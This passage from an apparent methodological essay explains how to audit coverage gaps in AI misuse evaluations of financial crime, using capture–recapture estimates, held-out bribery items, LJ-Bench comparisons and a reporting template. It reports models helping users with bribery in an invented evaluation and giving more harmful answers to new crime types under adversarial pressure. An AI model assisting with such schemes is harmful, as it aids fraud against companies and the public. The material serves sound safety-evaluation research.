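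Even so, the data include only firms that were caught at least once. Ormosi therefore treats the estimates as upper limits, since firms that always escape are probably harder to catch. Ormosi (2014) later published the study in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics*, with a data file that covers 588 firms up to 2009. A longer record makes the estimates more precise but still omits firms that were never caught.

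Capture–recapture is still a proposed way to count the scheme types missing from a misuse evaluation. Adding more sources would help, but a type that every source misses does not appear in any overlap between them. The auditor can report "at least 10 missing types if the sources are independent", but should not report 60 as the total.

### Rebuilding part of the test

A gap in coverage matters only if the model responds to the missing schemes differently from the recorded ones. An auditor can check this by rebuilding part of the test from a source that the evaluation's builders did not use.

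For bribery, a good held-out source would be companies' internal investigations, like the files Soltes obtained. The auditor might ask the same writers to produce 100 items from those files and 100 from court judgments not yet in the test. All 200 should follow the same instructions on length, detail and how openly the user states a criminal purpose. The auditor would then mix them so that whoever grades the replies doesn't know where an item came from.

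Writing fresh items from court judgments is useful even though the test already has some, because different writers may produce prompts that are easier or harder to refuse. If the auditor compared new items from other sources with the test's old ones, a difference in style could look like a difference between sources.

Suppose the model helps with 10 of the 100 court items and 22 of the 100 company items. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 22. That is reasonable evidence that the court record understates how often the model helps with bribery, but the size of the error is very uncertain. The auditor would need about 200 items from each source to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 20 percent.

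LJ-Bench offers a partial precedent. Tseng and colleagues compared three crime types new to their benchmark with the types that earlier benchmarks had covered. Under most kinds of adversarial pressure, models gave more harmful answers about the new types. The same team wrote all the questions, so this comparison is fairer than one between separate benchmarks. But it covers only three new types, and many of the models are now old. Models also gave more harmful answers to LJ-Bench's questions than to those in an earlier benchmark, AdvBench. That result is harder to interpret because LJ-Bench's questions average 19 words and AdvBench's 12, so both the topics and the level of detail differ.

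Real conversations could be another held-out source. Li, Hays and colleagues describe how Williams and colleagues (2026) test a new model on users' past conversations to predict how often known kinds of misbehaviour will occur after release. An AI company could look for financial misuse in the same way, though this method would miss requests that look honest.

If the two sources give similar rates, the evaluator can be more confident only to the extent that the held-out source contains offences the record misses. Court judgments from two countries, for example, might give similar rates because both contain mainly conspicuous schemes.

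### How an audit can go wrong

The easiest mistake is to take the list of offences from the same records as the test. An auditor who used FinSafetyBench's own 14 categories as the list would find every category well covered, because the builders collected items to fill those categories. A list taken from regulations has a milder version of this problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* praises AIR 2024 for documenting its coverage of regulated risks but notes that it doesn't specify which risks might arise outside official frameworks. Even LJ-Bench is not fully independent of the benchmarks it was compared with, since 35 of its types came from earlier benchmarks.

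Broad categories hide gaps too. If an auditor uses "fraud" as a single category, one case of a fake invoice is enough to count it as covered. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they got 78 combinations, and a larger share of likely use fell into combinations with too few examples. With an even finer division, about 95 percent of use fell into combinations with fewer than five examples. Hospital records sorted by diagnosis gave a similar figure.

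Making the categories ever finer does not solve the problem, because every fraud is unique in some detail. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a very fine division made nearly every item its own category, and the Good–Turing estimate stayed close to 100 percent. In the invented evaluation, if the auditor decides that four of the 12 types seen once are variants of common types, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 6 to 4 percent and the Chao1 estimate falls from 52 types to about 41.

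A sensible rule is to separate two schemes only if a model might respond to them differently. Bribes of $10,000 and $20,000 can share a category, but a payment the user calls a bribe should be counted separately from a bribe that looks like a consulting fee. The auditor should fix the categories before counting, then repeat the estimates with coarser and finer categories.

Finally, a full cell may contain unrealistic items. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) mapped 40 benchmarks to risk categories and found that most categories had several. For instance, nine benchmarks mainly tested the safety of groups of AI agents. But all nine ran in closed test environments with limited tools, and six measured safety but not whether the agents did anything useful.

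In a misuse evaluation, the cell for low-skill bribery might contain 36 items that all use hindsight wording, with the user calling the payment a bribe. The number of items would look sufficient, though none resembled what a cautious employee would type. An auditor should therefore read a random sample from each large cell and record how many items a real user could plausibly have written. This requires judgement, so it is better for two people to do it separately.

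### A reporting template

The results should fit on one page, next to the evaluation's headline score. The entries below are for the invented evaluation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | The model seldom helps employees commit or hide financial crime at their company |
| Source of items | 200 cases, drawn at random from one country's judgments, 2019–2024 |
| Independent list | Criminal, securities, tax and company law; stages from crime scripts |
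| Left out on purpose | Offences by outsiders, because the claim covers only employees |
| Tagging | Two taggers; agreement on skill 0.78 beyond chance; how the case came to light unknown for 70 items |
| Empty cells | Insider trading and accounting fraud with professional help |
| Thin cells | 8 of 12 have between 1 and 28 items |
| Missing types | 6% chance that the next judgment is of a new type; at least 12 types missing by Chao1; 10 by overlap with the accountants' list, probably too low |
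| Realism | 11 of 20 sampled bribery items resemble a plausible request |
| Held-out test | Bribery: 22% assistance on company files, 10% on court cases |
| Not tested | Scheme types that neither the courts nor the accountants know about |
| Revised claim | The model seldom helps low-skill employees with insider trading of the kind these courts punish |
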